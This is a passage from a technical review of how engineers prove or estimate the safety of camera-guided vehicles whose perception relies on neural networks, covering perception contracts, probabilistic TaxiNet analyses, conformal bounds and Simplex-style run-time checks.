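Astorga and colleagues studied the same car and a farm robot that steers between rows of crops, but they replaced the discs with logical formulas. Their method starts with pairs of true states and estimates taken from labelled images. A learning program proposes a decision tree that accepts all the pairs, and a solver searches for an accepted pair that would break the invariant. If the solver finds one, the learning program adds it to the data as a pair to reject and proposes a new tree. This repeats until the solver finds no counterexample.

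The resulting trees compare sums and differences of the true and estimated values with constants. Astorga and colleagues say that people can read these formulas but could hardly have written them, because a trained network's errors follow no pattern that a person would predict.

They also relaxed the invariant, so that V may grow as long as it stays below a threshold. For the car, they divided the states into 40 regions and ran six experiments, including two in which the speed could vary from 2.5 to 3 m/s. They report that the contracts also fitted new images collected as the vehicles drove in simulation.

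The network made dangerous errors on some of the training images. When the car was at the road edge and the camera faced away from the lane centre, the network often failed and the controller steered the car off the road. For these regions, Astorga and colleagues built contracts from the safe images only. Such a contract can be correct even though the network is known to violate it, so proving the contract correct doesn't by itself show that the car is safe there.

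The proof of correctness also has a smaller gap. The solver approximates trigonometric functions and sometimes returns false counterexamples. A second solver checks them, and if it finds that all of them are false, Astorga and colleagues accept the contract. They acknowledge that this is technically not a proof and suggest using stronger verification tools.

### Landing and drone racing: let the data set the size

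In the lane-keeping study, the researchers set the size of M(x) by what safety requires and then measure conformance. Li and colleagues instead choose the conformance they want first, fit a contract that achieves it, and then check whether the loop is safe. If it isn't, they narrow the list of conditions and try again.

Their main example is an aircraft that lands by camera. It starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m and must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes or break off the landing. A neural network finds key points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The environmental conditions are the ambient light level, from 0.2 to 1.2 with 1.0 as normal, and the angle of the sun.

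The program samples states and conditions, runs the actual perception code, and fits a centre by regression. It then chooses a radius that covers the desired share of the samples. Hoeffding's inequality determines how many samples are needed. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share is no lower than the measured share minus √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of samples. A gap of one percentage point with δ = 0.1% requires about 34,500 samples. Li and colleagues used 40,000.

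Another program then computes a set that contains every state the aircraft could reach if the estimates stay within the contract. If this set lies inside the required boxes, the proof is complete. If it lies partly outside, the program splits the set of starting positions and drops the conditions under which the estimates were furthest from the truth. If the set lies entirely outside at any moment, the program reports a counterexample.

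The second example is a drone with a 12-dimensional state that flies through a series of gates in fog and varying light. Because its perception is very sensitive to these conditions, Li and colleagues set a lower target for conformance.

| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Measured conformance | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
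| Safe simulated runs in accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe simulated runs in excluded conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

For the drone, the accepted conditions form a region around clear, bright weather. For the aircraft, the program excluded most settings with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15, as an engineer might expect. It also excluded nearly normal light when the sun was at 0.25 to 0.4 radians (14 to 23 degrees), because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. At the same sun angles, perception worked in ambient light of only 0.4 to 0.6 because the sun made up for the dimness. A person listing the accepted conditions by hand would probably have got both of these cases wrong.

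For a different set of starting positions, the program found no safe contract and returned a counterexample. All 30 simulated landings from it violated the requirement, so the method can reveal real failures as well as support a proof.

The simulated landings also fell short of the proof's premise. Of the roughly 30,000 estimates produced in 30 safe landings, 29,590 lay inside the contract. The other 410 or so average about 14 per landing, and the theorem stops covering a landing once one estimate falls outside. All 30 aircraft stayed in the boxes anyway, although one left the set of states that the program had computed as reachable. This suggests that the loop has some margin beyond what the proof uses, but 30 successes in 30 runs are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

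In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) strengthen the correctness condition by requiring a quantity like V to decrease over time for every estimate in the contract. The proof then shows that the vehicle converges to its intended path as well as staying in a safe region. They use the method to find the conditions under which a landing system remains stable, with images from rendered simulations and Google Earth.

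### Designing the controller around the error

The studies above examine how much error a given controller can tolerate. An engineer can also start from an error bound and design the controller to suit it. One way is to use optimisation with *measurement-robust control barrier functions*, which Miao and colleagues list among earlier methods for safe vision-based control.

A control barrier function h(x) is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the toy aircraft it could be 8 − |x|, the distance to the nearest edge. The controller may use only commands that keep h from falling too fast as the edge approaches, which in continuous time means dh/dt ≥ −αh for a positive constant α. Checking this condition requires the true state. The measurement-robust version checks it at the estimate instead and adds a margin that grows with the error bound, so the condition also holds at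 the true state. At each moment, an optimiser picks the permitted command closest to the one the ordinary controller would have given.

In a one-step version of the toy aircraft example, suppose the network reports 0 m and the error is at most 4 m. The aircraft could be up to 4 m to either side of the line, and the disturbance can add 2 m, so a correction of more than 2 m in either direction might take it off the strip. With perfect perception, the limit would be 6 m.

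A controller designed this way can tolerate an error of up to 6 m, compared with 4 m for the original controller. If the error is at most 6 m, the possible positions span at most 12 m. A controller that steers the middle of that span onto the centre line leaves the aircraft at most 6 m from the line, and the disturbance can then move it to at most 8 m. If the error can exceed 6 m, no controller of this kind can guarantee safety, because when the network reports 0 m, no single command is safe for all the possible positions.

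### A camera model inside the proof

The study of the taxiing Cessna, which used generated runway images, included the network in its proof. Hsieh and colleagues describe the result as a simpler network that maps the state and environment directly to an estimate and is easier for verification tools to handle than the full image pipeline.

A camera model can also come from geometry. NNLander-VeriF, a framework for verifying aircraft landing, encodes the equations of a perspective camera together with the neural network that controls the aircraft. Li and colleagues credit this approach with strong guarantees but note that it takes expertise to build and suits only one application. Hsieh and colleagues add that NNLander-VeriF works with black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. These images have 256 pixels, whereas a TaxiNet image has 72,000 pixels, each with three colour values.

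The newer learned models differ in how much variation they allow. The model in *Action-Guided Reachability* (2025) has only one image per state, so it cannot represent the same stretch of road at both noon and dusk. The model in *Stochastic World Models* (2026) allows a range of perception results for each state, which makes it closer to a contract.

Contract studies also use artificial images, but outside the proof of correctness. Li and colleagues built the drone's simulator with a neural radiance field, a network trained on photographs of a place to render it from new viewpoints. They used the rendered images to fit the contract and measure conformance. If the renderer is inaccurate, an engineer can measure conformance again on real photographs, and the proof of correctness for that contract still holds. When the camera model is part of the proof, replacing it means verifying the whole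 loop again.

### Why accept a premise that is only tested

Astorga and colleagues say that nobody can prove conformance to a contract, for the same reason that nobody can prove the 4 m bound. They argue for contracts because perception otherwise has no specification. A contract specifies how accurate LaneNet needs to be at each position in the lane, whereas a tester without one knows only that it should be accurate.

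A stated bound on perception error lets testers check each labelled image separately, without running the whole vehicle, and generate difficult images to look for a violation. Miao and colleagues point out that ordinary software engineering depends on specifications for unit tests and modular design, and contracts make some of this possible for neural perception.

Testing against a contract can also reveal errors that do no harm during the test. Astorga and colleagues consider a car driving on a dry road. A test that only checks whether the car stays in its invariant may miss an error in the perception estimate that would be dangerous at a higher speed or on a wet surface. The contract accounts for those cases, so the error counts as a violation. Testing against the contract requires extra sensors to measure the car's true position. These are missing in normal operation, so Miao and colleagues,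 and Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, work backwards from an estimate to the states that could have produced it.

The argument for using contracts as specifications is convincing, but it supports better testing, not a complete proof. The theorem requires every estimate to lie inside the contract, and the measured share that does is 92.4% for the landing system and 72.4% for the drone. More samples would make these figures more certain without raising them.

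The statistics also assume that the vehicle will meet states and conditions in the same proportions as the test data. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the share of conforming estimates as the probability that the vehicle is safe, because nobody knows how their evenly spread test data relate to real driving. Li and colleagues say their results hold only while conditions in use match those in the sample, and they call for methods that detect a mismatch.

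## The case for attaching a probability to the assumption

Supporters of a probabilistic treatment consider violations like those in Li and colleagues' simulated landings normal. A large network processing real camera images will sometimes break any error bound that is tight enough to be useful, so a proof that assumes "the error never exceeds 4 m" has a false premise. They would rather estimate how often the bound fails and how often a failure ends with the aircraft off the taxiway. A risk assessment needs these estimates anyway, because it considers both how likely an accident is and how bad it would be.

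Păsăreanu and colleagues have analysed TaxiNet both ways. In their study of assumption generation, they let the network's estimates be arbitrarily wrong and work out what the loop needs from them. In their closed-loop study, they count the errors the network actually makes and calculate the consequences.

### TaxiNet as a table of probabilities

The calculation needs a finite list of states, so the analysis divides the taxiway into five bands, with edges at 1.6, 4.8 and 8 m on either side of the centre line, and groups headings as straight (within about 11.7 degrees of the line), turned left or turned right. This gives 15 states, and any position or heading beyond Boeing's safety limits counts as an error.

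Păsăreanu and colleagues then use Boeing's 11,108 images to build a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts how often the network outputs each class for each true class. In 7,035 of the images the aircraft points straight along the taxiway, and the network classifies 4,748 of these correctly, a fraction of 0.675. The model uses this fraction as the probability of a correct heading output whenever the aircraft is straight. A random draw from the table replaces the camera and the network, so the size of the network no longer matters.

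The controller and the aircraft's motion follow fixed rules, so each estimate drawn leads to one next state. The loop is now a *Markov chain*, a system whose next state depends only on the present state and on chance. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is the total probability of the estimates that would make the controller take the aircraft there.

A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows the arithmetic. Suppose an aircraft can be at the centre of the taxiway, near the edge or off it. When the aircraft is at the centre, the network is right 90% of the time, and a wrong reading makes the controller steer towards the edge. When the aircraft is near the edge, the network is right 80% of the time and the controller steers back. The other 20% of the time, the network reports "centre", the controller does nothing, and the aircraft rolls off.

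| Step | Centre | Edge | Off the taxiway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 89% | 9% | 2% |
| 3 | 87.3% | 8.9% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 85.7% | 8.7% | 5.6% |

After the first step, 90% of the aircraft are at the centre and 10% are at the edge. In the second step, 90% of those at the centre stay there and 80% of those at the edge return, which puts 89% of all the aircraft at the centre. After 30 steps, about 42% have left the taxiway, although the network is right at least 80% of the time in every state.

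Păsăreanu and colleagues do this calculation for TaxiNet with PRISM, a program that analyses Markov chains. They plot the probabilities of leaving the taxiway and of turning too far against the number of steps. Multiplying out by hand the chain in the paper's appendix gives about a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway and a 1.7% chance of turning too far within four steps. They also repeat the analysis with a guard on the network's activations.

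The probabilities behind these results are estimates. With 7,035 images, the 0.675 is accurate to about one percentage point either way, at 95% confidence. The leftmost band has only 398 images, and the share of them that the network places in the centre band is uncertain by nearly five points either way. The least certain entries are the ones that matter most, because an aircraft near the edge has the least room for a mistake. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to turn the image counts into a confidence interval for the final probability. FACT did not get beyond a horizon of four steps within two hours, so the probabilities for longer runs have no confidence intervals.

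The chain also draws a new estimate at every step, independently of the previous error. Images taken moments apart show the same light and shadow, so a scene that has caused an error once may well cause it again. In the toy table at the start, the aircraft left the strip because the same 6 m error occurred three times in a row.

### Bright and dark as separate tables

Watson and colleagues remove part of this problem by building one table for bright images and another for dark ones. The excerpts they print give these counts:

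| True state | Network's estimate | Bright | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre band, straight | correct | 964 | 499 |
| Centre band, straight | centre band, turned left | 44 | 621 |
| Centre band, turned right | correct | 258 | 84 |
| Centre band, turned right | centre band, straight | 3 | 188 |
| Next band to the left, straight | correct | 475 | 125 |
| Next band to the left, straight | centre band, turned left | 39 | 765 |

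The network is wrong more often in the dark, and it tends to classify the aircraft as pointing further left than it is. When it misclassifies a straight aircraft as pointing left, the controller turns the aircraft to the right. The network then often classifies the turned aircraft as straight, so the controller does not undo the turn. A single accuracy figure, even one for the dark images alone, would not show that these errors reinforce each other.

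A *scenario* is a lighting condition that lasts for a fixed time, here 20 steps. Watson and colleagues summarize each scenario with a vector b, which gives the probability of an error from each starting state, and a matrix A, which gives the probabilities of ending in each non-error state. To join two scenarios, they compute b₁ + A₁b₂, the probability of an error in the first plus the probability of completing the first without an error and then having one in the second. Building the summaries for all the TaxiNet scenarios took about 80 seconds, and joining them takes almost no time, while running PRISM on a chain of 64 bright scenarios took 482 seconds.

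The next table gives the probability of an error over two scenarios, or 40 steps. The assumption about the starting position holds with a probability of at least 90%, and the remaining probability goes to the worst starting states.

| Light | Start centred and straight | Start at the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
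| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| One pooled table | 30.7% | 39.9% |

The pooled table treats the light as if it changed at random from one step to the next. Its figure of 30.7% is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in good light and far too low for one that taxis in the dark. An operator could act on the separate figures, for example by restricting the system to daylight.

Watson and colleagues also bound the error when nobody knows the order in which light and dark will come. They look for a condition φ on the aircraft's likely positions such that, if φ holds at the start of any scenario, the chance of an error during it is at most ε, and φ holds again at the end for the aircraft still on the taxiway. The chance of an error in any sequence of k scenarios is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright and dark scenarios in any order, they prove this with ε = 0.306, which gives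 a bound of 52% for two scenarios and 84% for five. For bright scenarios alone, ε = 0.01 is enough, which gives a bound of 9.6% for ten.

Watson and colleagues applied the same method to a simulated model racing car that senses the track with a laser scanner. From a good starting position, the car had an error probability of 33.8% over four left turns, 6.9% over four right turns and zero on straights. They suggest that a designer might accept the car on a clockwise track but rework it before using it on an anticlockwise one. They advise taking the absolute figures "with a grain of salt" because their models are high-level abstractions. The comparisons between conditions seem more trustworthy than the rates, since much of the model's crudeness affects both conditions being compared.

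### Confidence in the assumption during operation

A Markov chain gives one figure per scenario before the vehicle moves. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, start from a closed-loop proof and estimate, at each moment while the vehicle operates, the probability that the proof's assumptions hold.

One approach splits the assumption into parts and gives each part its own monitor, because a single monitor for everything a proof assumes would be hard to build. In its examples, one part concerns the vehicle's state and the other concerns whether the vehicle's recent behaviour fits the model in the proof. The proof applies only if both parts hold.

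Each monitor outputs a number between 0 and 1, which is useful as a probability only if it is *calibrated*. Among all the moments at which a calibrated monitor reports 0.8, the assumption holds 80% of the time. Raw monitors often fail this test. Ruchkin and colleagues correct them by Platt scaling, which replaces an output m with

m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(c · log(m / (1 − m)) + d))

and chooses c and d to fit runs in which the truth is known. They measure what remains in two ways. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the reported and the true probability. The conservative calibration error counts only overconfidence, and takes the largest overstatement at any level of confidence, because overstating safety is the dangerous mistake.

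The simplest way to combine the monitors is to multiply their confidences. If one reports 0.9 and the other 0.8, the product is 0.72, which is exact if the two parts fail independently. If the second part fails whenever the first does, for example because fog affects both, the probability that both hold is 0.8. If they never fail together, it is 0.7. The product is a fair guess at these confidences, but it can be further off when they are lower.

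Estimating the probability that the assumption holds is useful only if the estimate also helps predict accidents. Ruchkin and colleagues make this connection with two conditions. At most a share e₁ of the real runs that the model in the proof cannot reproduce may end safely, and at most a share e₂ of the model's runs that violate the assumption may end safely. Under these conditions, they prove that the probability of staying safe once the assumption has failed is at most e₁ + e₂. This upper bound makes an alarm informative, because low confidence in the assumption is a real warning if violations usually lead to accidents. They also prove that, when the monitor's calibration error e₃ is included, the gap between the reported confidence and the true probability of safety is on average at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃.

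They tested the method on two simulated systems. In the mountain car, a standard exercise in machine learning, a car with a weak engine has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other, and it fails if it has not reached the top in 110 steps. The other is an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline, and in about a third of its runs a fin gets stuck. The table shows how well each monitor separates runs that will end safely from runs that will not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

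| | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 2,002 | 194 |
| First monitor alone | 0.699 | 0.796 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.674 | 0.659 |
| Product of the two | 0.784 | 0.821 |
| Chance of safety with the assumption violated | 18% | 6% |

The product did better than either of its parts, though only narrowly for the underwater vehicle. Methods that learn from joint records of both monitors did better on some measures, but they need those records. At the confidence level where it was most overconfident, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both systems. Ruchkin and colleagues then recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the overstatement but raised the average gap between reported and true probability from 0.107 to 0.310. For the mountain car, the overstatement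 barely changed. They suggest using such a confidence as an early warning and leaving the final decision about safety to something else.

In both systems the neural network is the controller and the sensor readings come from short formulas with added noise, so these results are weak evidence about camera-based perception. The low chances of safety in the last row may not hold for cameras either. The assumption in a perception contract covers the worst case, and a vehicle can violate it repeatedly without harm, as the landing aircraft did. In that case e₂ could be close to 1, the ceiling would be uninformative, and a well-calibrated monitor would predict violations but not accidents.

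### Bounds with a stated coverage

*Conformal prediction* uses measured errors to set a bound that holds with a chosen probability. It requires no knowledge of the network and works for any distribution of errors. For the toy aircraft, suppose an engineer measures the perception error on 99 images that the network has not trained on. The engineer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and uses the 95th, say 3.2 m, as the bound. If the next image comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ordering, so it has at least a 95% probability of being within the bound. For n images and a permitted miss rate α, the bound is the error in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

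The only condition is that the old and new images are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent images from the same source meet this condition. The 3.2 m bound is within the 4 m that the control loop can tolerate, so the engineer can use it in the safety proof and attach the 95% probability to the proof's conclusion about the next step.

The 95% is an average over the calibration sets that the engineer might have collected, but the engineer has only one. With 99 independent calibration errors, there is about a 44% chance that the bound covers fewer than 95% of future errors. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) reports this effect in experiments on predicting robot failures, where many individual predictors missed the guaranteed level although the average met it. The paper favours another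 statistical method, PAC-Bayes, which lets the engineer make the share of bad predictors as small as desired. More calibration data also reduces how much the coverage varies between calibration sets.

The 95% is also an average over states. If 90% of the images come from near the centre line and the bound covers all of them, it can miss half of the images from near the edge and still reach 95% overall. The 95% applies to one image at a time, so a run of 30 steps contains an average of 1.5 errors beyond the bound.

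A stricter bound would reduce these misses but make the proof harder. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* explains that when the proof computes the reachable states, the looseness of the bound compounds from step to step. Earlier work tightened the bounds by letting them vary with time. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) let them vary with the vehicle's state, because perception is often worse in some places than in others, regardless of time. On the mountain car, this gave tighter safety guarantees than the best earlier method. In the toy loop, a bound of 2 m for an aircraft within 4 m of the line limits its next offset to 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 m, whereas a uniform bound of 4 m allows 6 m.

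For a network that chooses among classes, conformal prediction returns a set of classes instead of a distance. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses such sets on a small simulated robot that follows a taxiway through the same 15 states as TaxiNet. The paper first works out which of the commands left, right and straight are safe enough in each state, assuming perfect perception. During operation, the network outputs a set of possible states, and a component called a *shield* allows only commands that are safe enough in all of them. If there are no such commands, the robot is stuck.

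Scarbro and colleagues calculated the outcomes over runs of up to 30 steps with coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5%. The robot was generally less likely to leave the taxiway with their shield than with one that relied on a single estimate. Higher coverage reduced that probability further, but the network then produced larger sets and the robot got stuck more often. The robot completed more runs than with the simpler shield at 95% coverage, but fewer at the higher levels. They prove a bound for whole runs only for a robot with perfect perception that never gets stuck, and even at the strictest setting they tried, that bound allows a 96% chance of failure over 30 steps.

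### When operation stops resembling the data

All of these numbers come from a collection of images or runs, and they hold for operation that resembles it. Păsăreanu and colleagues say that the Markov chain assumes representative images and no later shift in conditions. In the two lighting tables, the probability of an error with the same network, controller and starting position was 3% in good light and 55.1% in the dark, so an engineer who had collected only bright images would have reported 3%.

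Defenders of the approach can reply that separate scenarios reduce the assumption to one about each condition, and that the rule for arbitrary sequences removes the need to predict the order in which conditions occur. But someone has to list the conditions, and neither table covers dusk. Watson and colleagues leave such gradual shifts to future work. For the gap between simulation and reality, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends robust conformal prediction, which widens the bound until it holds for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data. The engineer then has to decide how far the real world might be from the simulator, which can't be determined from the calibration data.

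The safety mechanism can cause a shift even in constant weather. Scarbro and colleagues point out that their calibration images represent an unshielded robot that picks its commands at random. A shielded robot spends its time in different places, so the 95% may not hold for it. They propose alternating between building the shield and collecting new images with it, but have not yet tried this.

Perception contracts face the same criticism, but the two approaches respond differently to small errors in the data. If an entry in the TaxiNet table is off by a percentage point, the calculated chance of leaving the taxiway changes a little, whereas a single estimate outside a contract voids the theorem for that run. A large shift in conditions undermines both approaches. There is then no outward sign that the calculated probability no longer applies, unless something on board, such as a light sensor,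 detects that the vehicle has left the conditions in which the table's data were collected.

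## The case for a simple verified check around the network

Contracts and probabilities both depend on test images that resemble those the camera will capture later. The *Simplex architecture* avoids this dependence because its safety proof needs no claim about how good the network is. An untrusted controller, here the one that steers by the network's estimates, runs the vehicle most of the time. At every step, a verified rule decides whether that controller or a simpler *fallback controller* steers. The engineer proves that the fallback and the rule are safe together.

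Seto, Krogh and colleagues presented the architecture in 1998 as a way to upgrade control systems, and Lui Sha summed up the idea in the title of a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) treats it as one form of *run-time assurance* (RTA), which limits what an untrusted function can do during operation instead of assuring it at design time.

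Hobbs and colleagues open with an example in which the untrusted controller is a human. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Such a system works whatever the cause of the dive. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller, which is a large advantage when that controller is a network that developers keep retraining.

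### The switching rule

The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the fallback controller can still keep the vehicle safe. It is usually smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything but cannot stop in time.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a rover whose fallback brakes as hard as it can. The rover needs a distance of v²/2a to stop from speed v with deceleration a, so the recoverable region contains every state in which the nearest obstacle is further away than that. At each step, a switching rule computes where the untrusted controller's proposed command could take the rover one step later. If the rover could be outside the recoverable region, the fallback takes over immediately. Waiting until the rover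 has left the region would be too late, because the proof about the fallback covers only rovers that start inside it.

For the toy aircraft, suppose for now that a trusted instrument measures the true offset x and that the fallback steers back by half of x. The next offset is then at most 6 m, as with perfect perception, so the whole strip is recoverable. If the network's controller proposes a correction u, the disturbance can move the aircraft up to 2 m from x + u. The monitor therefore uses the network's command if |x + u| ≤ 6 and the fallback's command otherwise.

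The rule changes the earlier run (error −6 m, disturbance +2 m) at the third step:

| Step | True offset x | Estimate | Proposed u | x + u | Who steers | Next offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | −6 m | +3 m | 3 m | network | 5 m |
| 2 | 5 m | −1 m | +0.5 m | 5.5 m | network | 7.5 m |
| 3 | 7.5 m | 1.5 m | −0.75 m | 6.75 m | fallback (−3.75 m) | 5.75 m |

The aircraft now stays on the strip. The rule accepts exactly the estimates in the largest correct perception contract for this loop, but the engineer no longer needs evidence that the network's estimates satisfy that contract, because Simplex checks each command and can replace it.

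The better the fallback, the less often the rule has to intervene. Suppose the fallback can only brake, the aircraft takes two steps to stop, and the disturbance can push it 2 m sideways during each step. Then only offsets up to 4 m are recoverable, and the rule tightens to |x + u| ≤ 2. At 4 m from the line, a perfect estimate just passes, and any error that makes the aircraft seem closer to the line triggers the brakes. The aircraft would be safe but would often stop for errors that a better fallback could tolerate.

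### Checking a plan instead of proving the fallback

Proving a fallback safe in advance can be difficult. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) note that there is a standard method for linear systems with linear constraints but no direct one for nonlinear systems. In their architecture, neither controller needs a proof. The main controller proposes one command, and the fallback extends it into a plan, such as "this command, then brake to a stop". A decision module simulates the plan or, if there are disturbances, computes every state the plan could lead to. If the vehicle stays safe throughout and can safely repeat the last command forever, the module stores the plan and carries out its first command. Otherwise it discards the new plan and continues with the stored one.

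For the toy aircraft with the braking fallback, the first proposal in the table is +3 m. The resulting plan could reach 3 + 2 = 5 m after one step and 9 m by the time the aircraft stops. The module rejects it and follows the stored plan, which is to brake on the centre line, with a drift of at most 4 m.

Safety follows by induction. The vehicle starts with a safe plan, and the module only replaces a safe plan with another safe one, so neither controller can cause an accident however bad its output is. A late answer is harmless too, because the module can use the stored plan while it waits. A module that rejected every plan would be just as safe, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the main controller keeps control throughout if its commands are always recoverable and the fallback and the module find a safe plan whenever one exists.

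The tests used simulated F-16s that start on a circle and fly towards the opposite side. The fallback uses neural networks meant for collision avoidance between two aircraft, adapted to larger groups. The module requires a separation of 1,500 feet.

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
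| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft far off their routes. Adding the check let them fly much more directly. In these runs, the check used the exact state of every aircraft and predicted their motion with the simulator's own equations, so conditions were as favourable as possible.

### Giving control back to the network

In the traditional Simplex design, according to Phan and colleagues, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. This is reasonable for testing a new controller but would end a car's journey after one bad estimate. Neural Simplex adds a second rule for returning control to the network. One version simulates the network and the vehicle for a number of steps and switches back if the first rule would not intervene during that time. Another switches back when the state is far enough from the boundary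 at which the fallback would take over. The first rule still checks every command, so a poorly chosen second rule reduces performance but not safety.

In the toy example, suppose the network regains control once the aircraft is within 5 m of the line. With the same error and disturbance, the fallback brings the aircraft to 5.75 m and then 4.875 m, the network takes it back out to about 7.4 m, and the fallback takes over again. The aircraft stays within the strip but keeps weaving.

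Phan and colleagues train the network further while the fallback steers. The network keeps proposing commands, a simulation works out what each would have done, and the training penalises the unrecoverable ones. They compared this with a more obvious scheme that trains the network on the fallback's commands whenever its own are unsafe. They used each scheme to train controllers for an inverted pendulum (a pole that the controller must keep upright) over a million steps, then tested the controllers from 1,000 random starting states. The controllers trained on the fallback's commands produced an unrecoverable command in every test run, while those trained with penalties produced none.

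This is harder to do when the network's input comes from a camera. Simulating the network several steps ahead requires the images it would receive in those steps, and generating them requires the camera model that nobody can fully verify. Retraining also requires the true state, to determine which commands were bad.

### When the rule reads the network's estimate

The guarantees above assume that the rule knows where the vehicle is. Phan and colleagues call this assumption full observability, and add that a system without it can typically reconstruct its state from past observations and actions, though the process is prone to error. A camera-guided vehicle lacks full observability.

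If the rule for the toy aircraft uses the estimate instead of x, it computes 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 at the third step. That is far below 6, so the network keeps control and the aircraft leaves the strip at 8.75 m. The fallback would not help either, because half of 1.5 m is the same weak correction that the network's controller proposed.

The rule can include a margin for the error, as a measurement-robust control barrier function does. With the 4 m bound, the estimate plus u must be at most 2 m from the line. Mehmood and colleagues do something similar for seven simulated robots with uncertain positions and speeds. Their module takes about 1.5 milliseconds to compute all the states the robots could reach. But the margin depends on the perception assumption that the monitor was supposed to check. If the error is 6 m, the aircraft at 7.5 m still passes the stricter test.

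The remaining option is a second source of information that does not pass through the network. It has to provide enough information to prevent an accident but not enough to drive, because a vehicle with a trusted measurement of everything the network reports could steer by that measurement and would not need the network.

### An obstacle detector with stated limits

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies this to cars that fail to notice obstacles. It examines four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. The software did not detect a truck in one crash, a semi-trailer in another and a crash barrier in a third. In the fourth, it ignored a pedestrian because its classification of her kept changing.

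Avoiding a collision takes less information than driving. The car has to know that something solid is ahead and roughly how far away it is, but not whether it is a lorry or a wall. It can ignore anything completely hidden behind an obstacle it has already found. Underestimating the distance to an obstacle causes needless braking, but overestimating it can cause a crash, so only overestimates need a strict limit.

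The check uses Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm with no neural network, on data from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with a vertical stack of rotating laser beams. For each direction, the algorithm starts with the lowest beam, which hits the road, and computes the slope of the line from each laser point to the next. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm treats the point as part of an obstacle.

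Suppose two beams hit an upright obstacle on a flat road. The slope goes from 0 degrees on the road to some angle α at the first point on the obstacle, and then to 90 degrees at the second. The two changes are α and 90 − α, and one of them must be at least 45 degrees, so the algorithm cannot miss the obstacle. If only one beam hits it, detection depends on a further condition. Bansal and colleagues use the beam angles to calculate how tall an obstacle must be at each distance for detection to be certain. For the LiDAR on Waymo's test cars, that height was under 0.5 m everywhere within its 75 m range.

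The proof assumes that at least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle and that the obstacle is wide enough for a beam to strike it, which at 75 m means about 17 cm. It also assumes that every beam that hits something solid returns a signal, which may not happen in rain, dust or fog, or with very reflective or transparent surfaces. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the sensor's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth.

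The guaranteed detection distance D then sets a speed limit. A car at speed v with a computing delay L and a deceleration a needs a distance of vL + v²/2a to stop. Setting this equal to D and solving for v gives

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

In the simulated setup, the check has to detect the back of a car 0.75 m high. With a = 7.5 m/s² and a delay of L = 0.01 s, the speed limit is 17.71 m/s (about 64 km/h) for a detection distance of about 21 m. Haze that cut this distance to 10 m would lower the limit to about 12 m/s. The assumed delay looks optimistic, since the measured worst-case times for the detector and the code that reacts to it add up to 48 ms, but using 48 ms only lowers the limit to about 17.4 m/s.

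At run time, the safety software compares the obstacles it detects with those the network detects. If the network has missed an obstacle that the car could hit before stopping, the safety software brakes. Otherwise, the ordinary driving software stays in control.

### Tests of Perception Simplex

Bansal and colleagues first ran the detector on real data from 16 clear-weather scenes in Waymo's public dataset. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, of which 7,565 were within the detector's stated limits and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison with the labels counted 7,402 of these as detected and 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected the 163 by eye and concluded that none were real misses, attributing 153 to labels that were larger than the real object or out of place, and 10 to one vehicle that the algorithm had found but split into several pieces.

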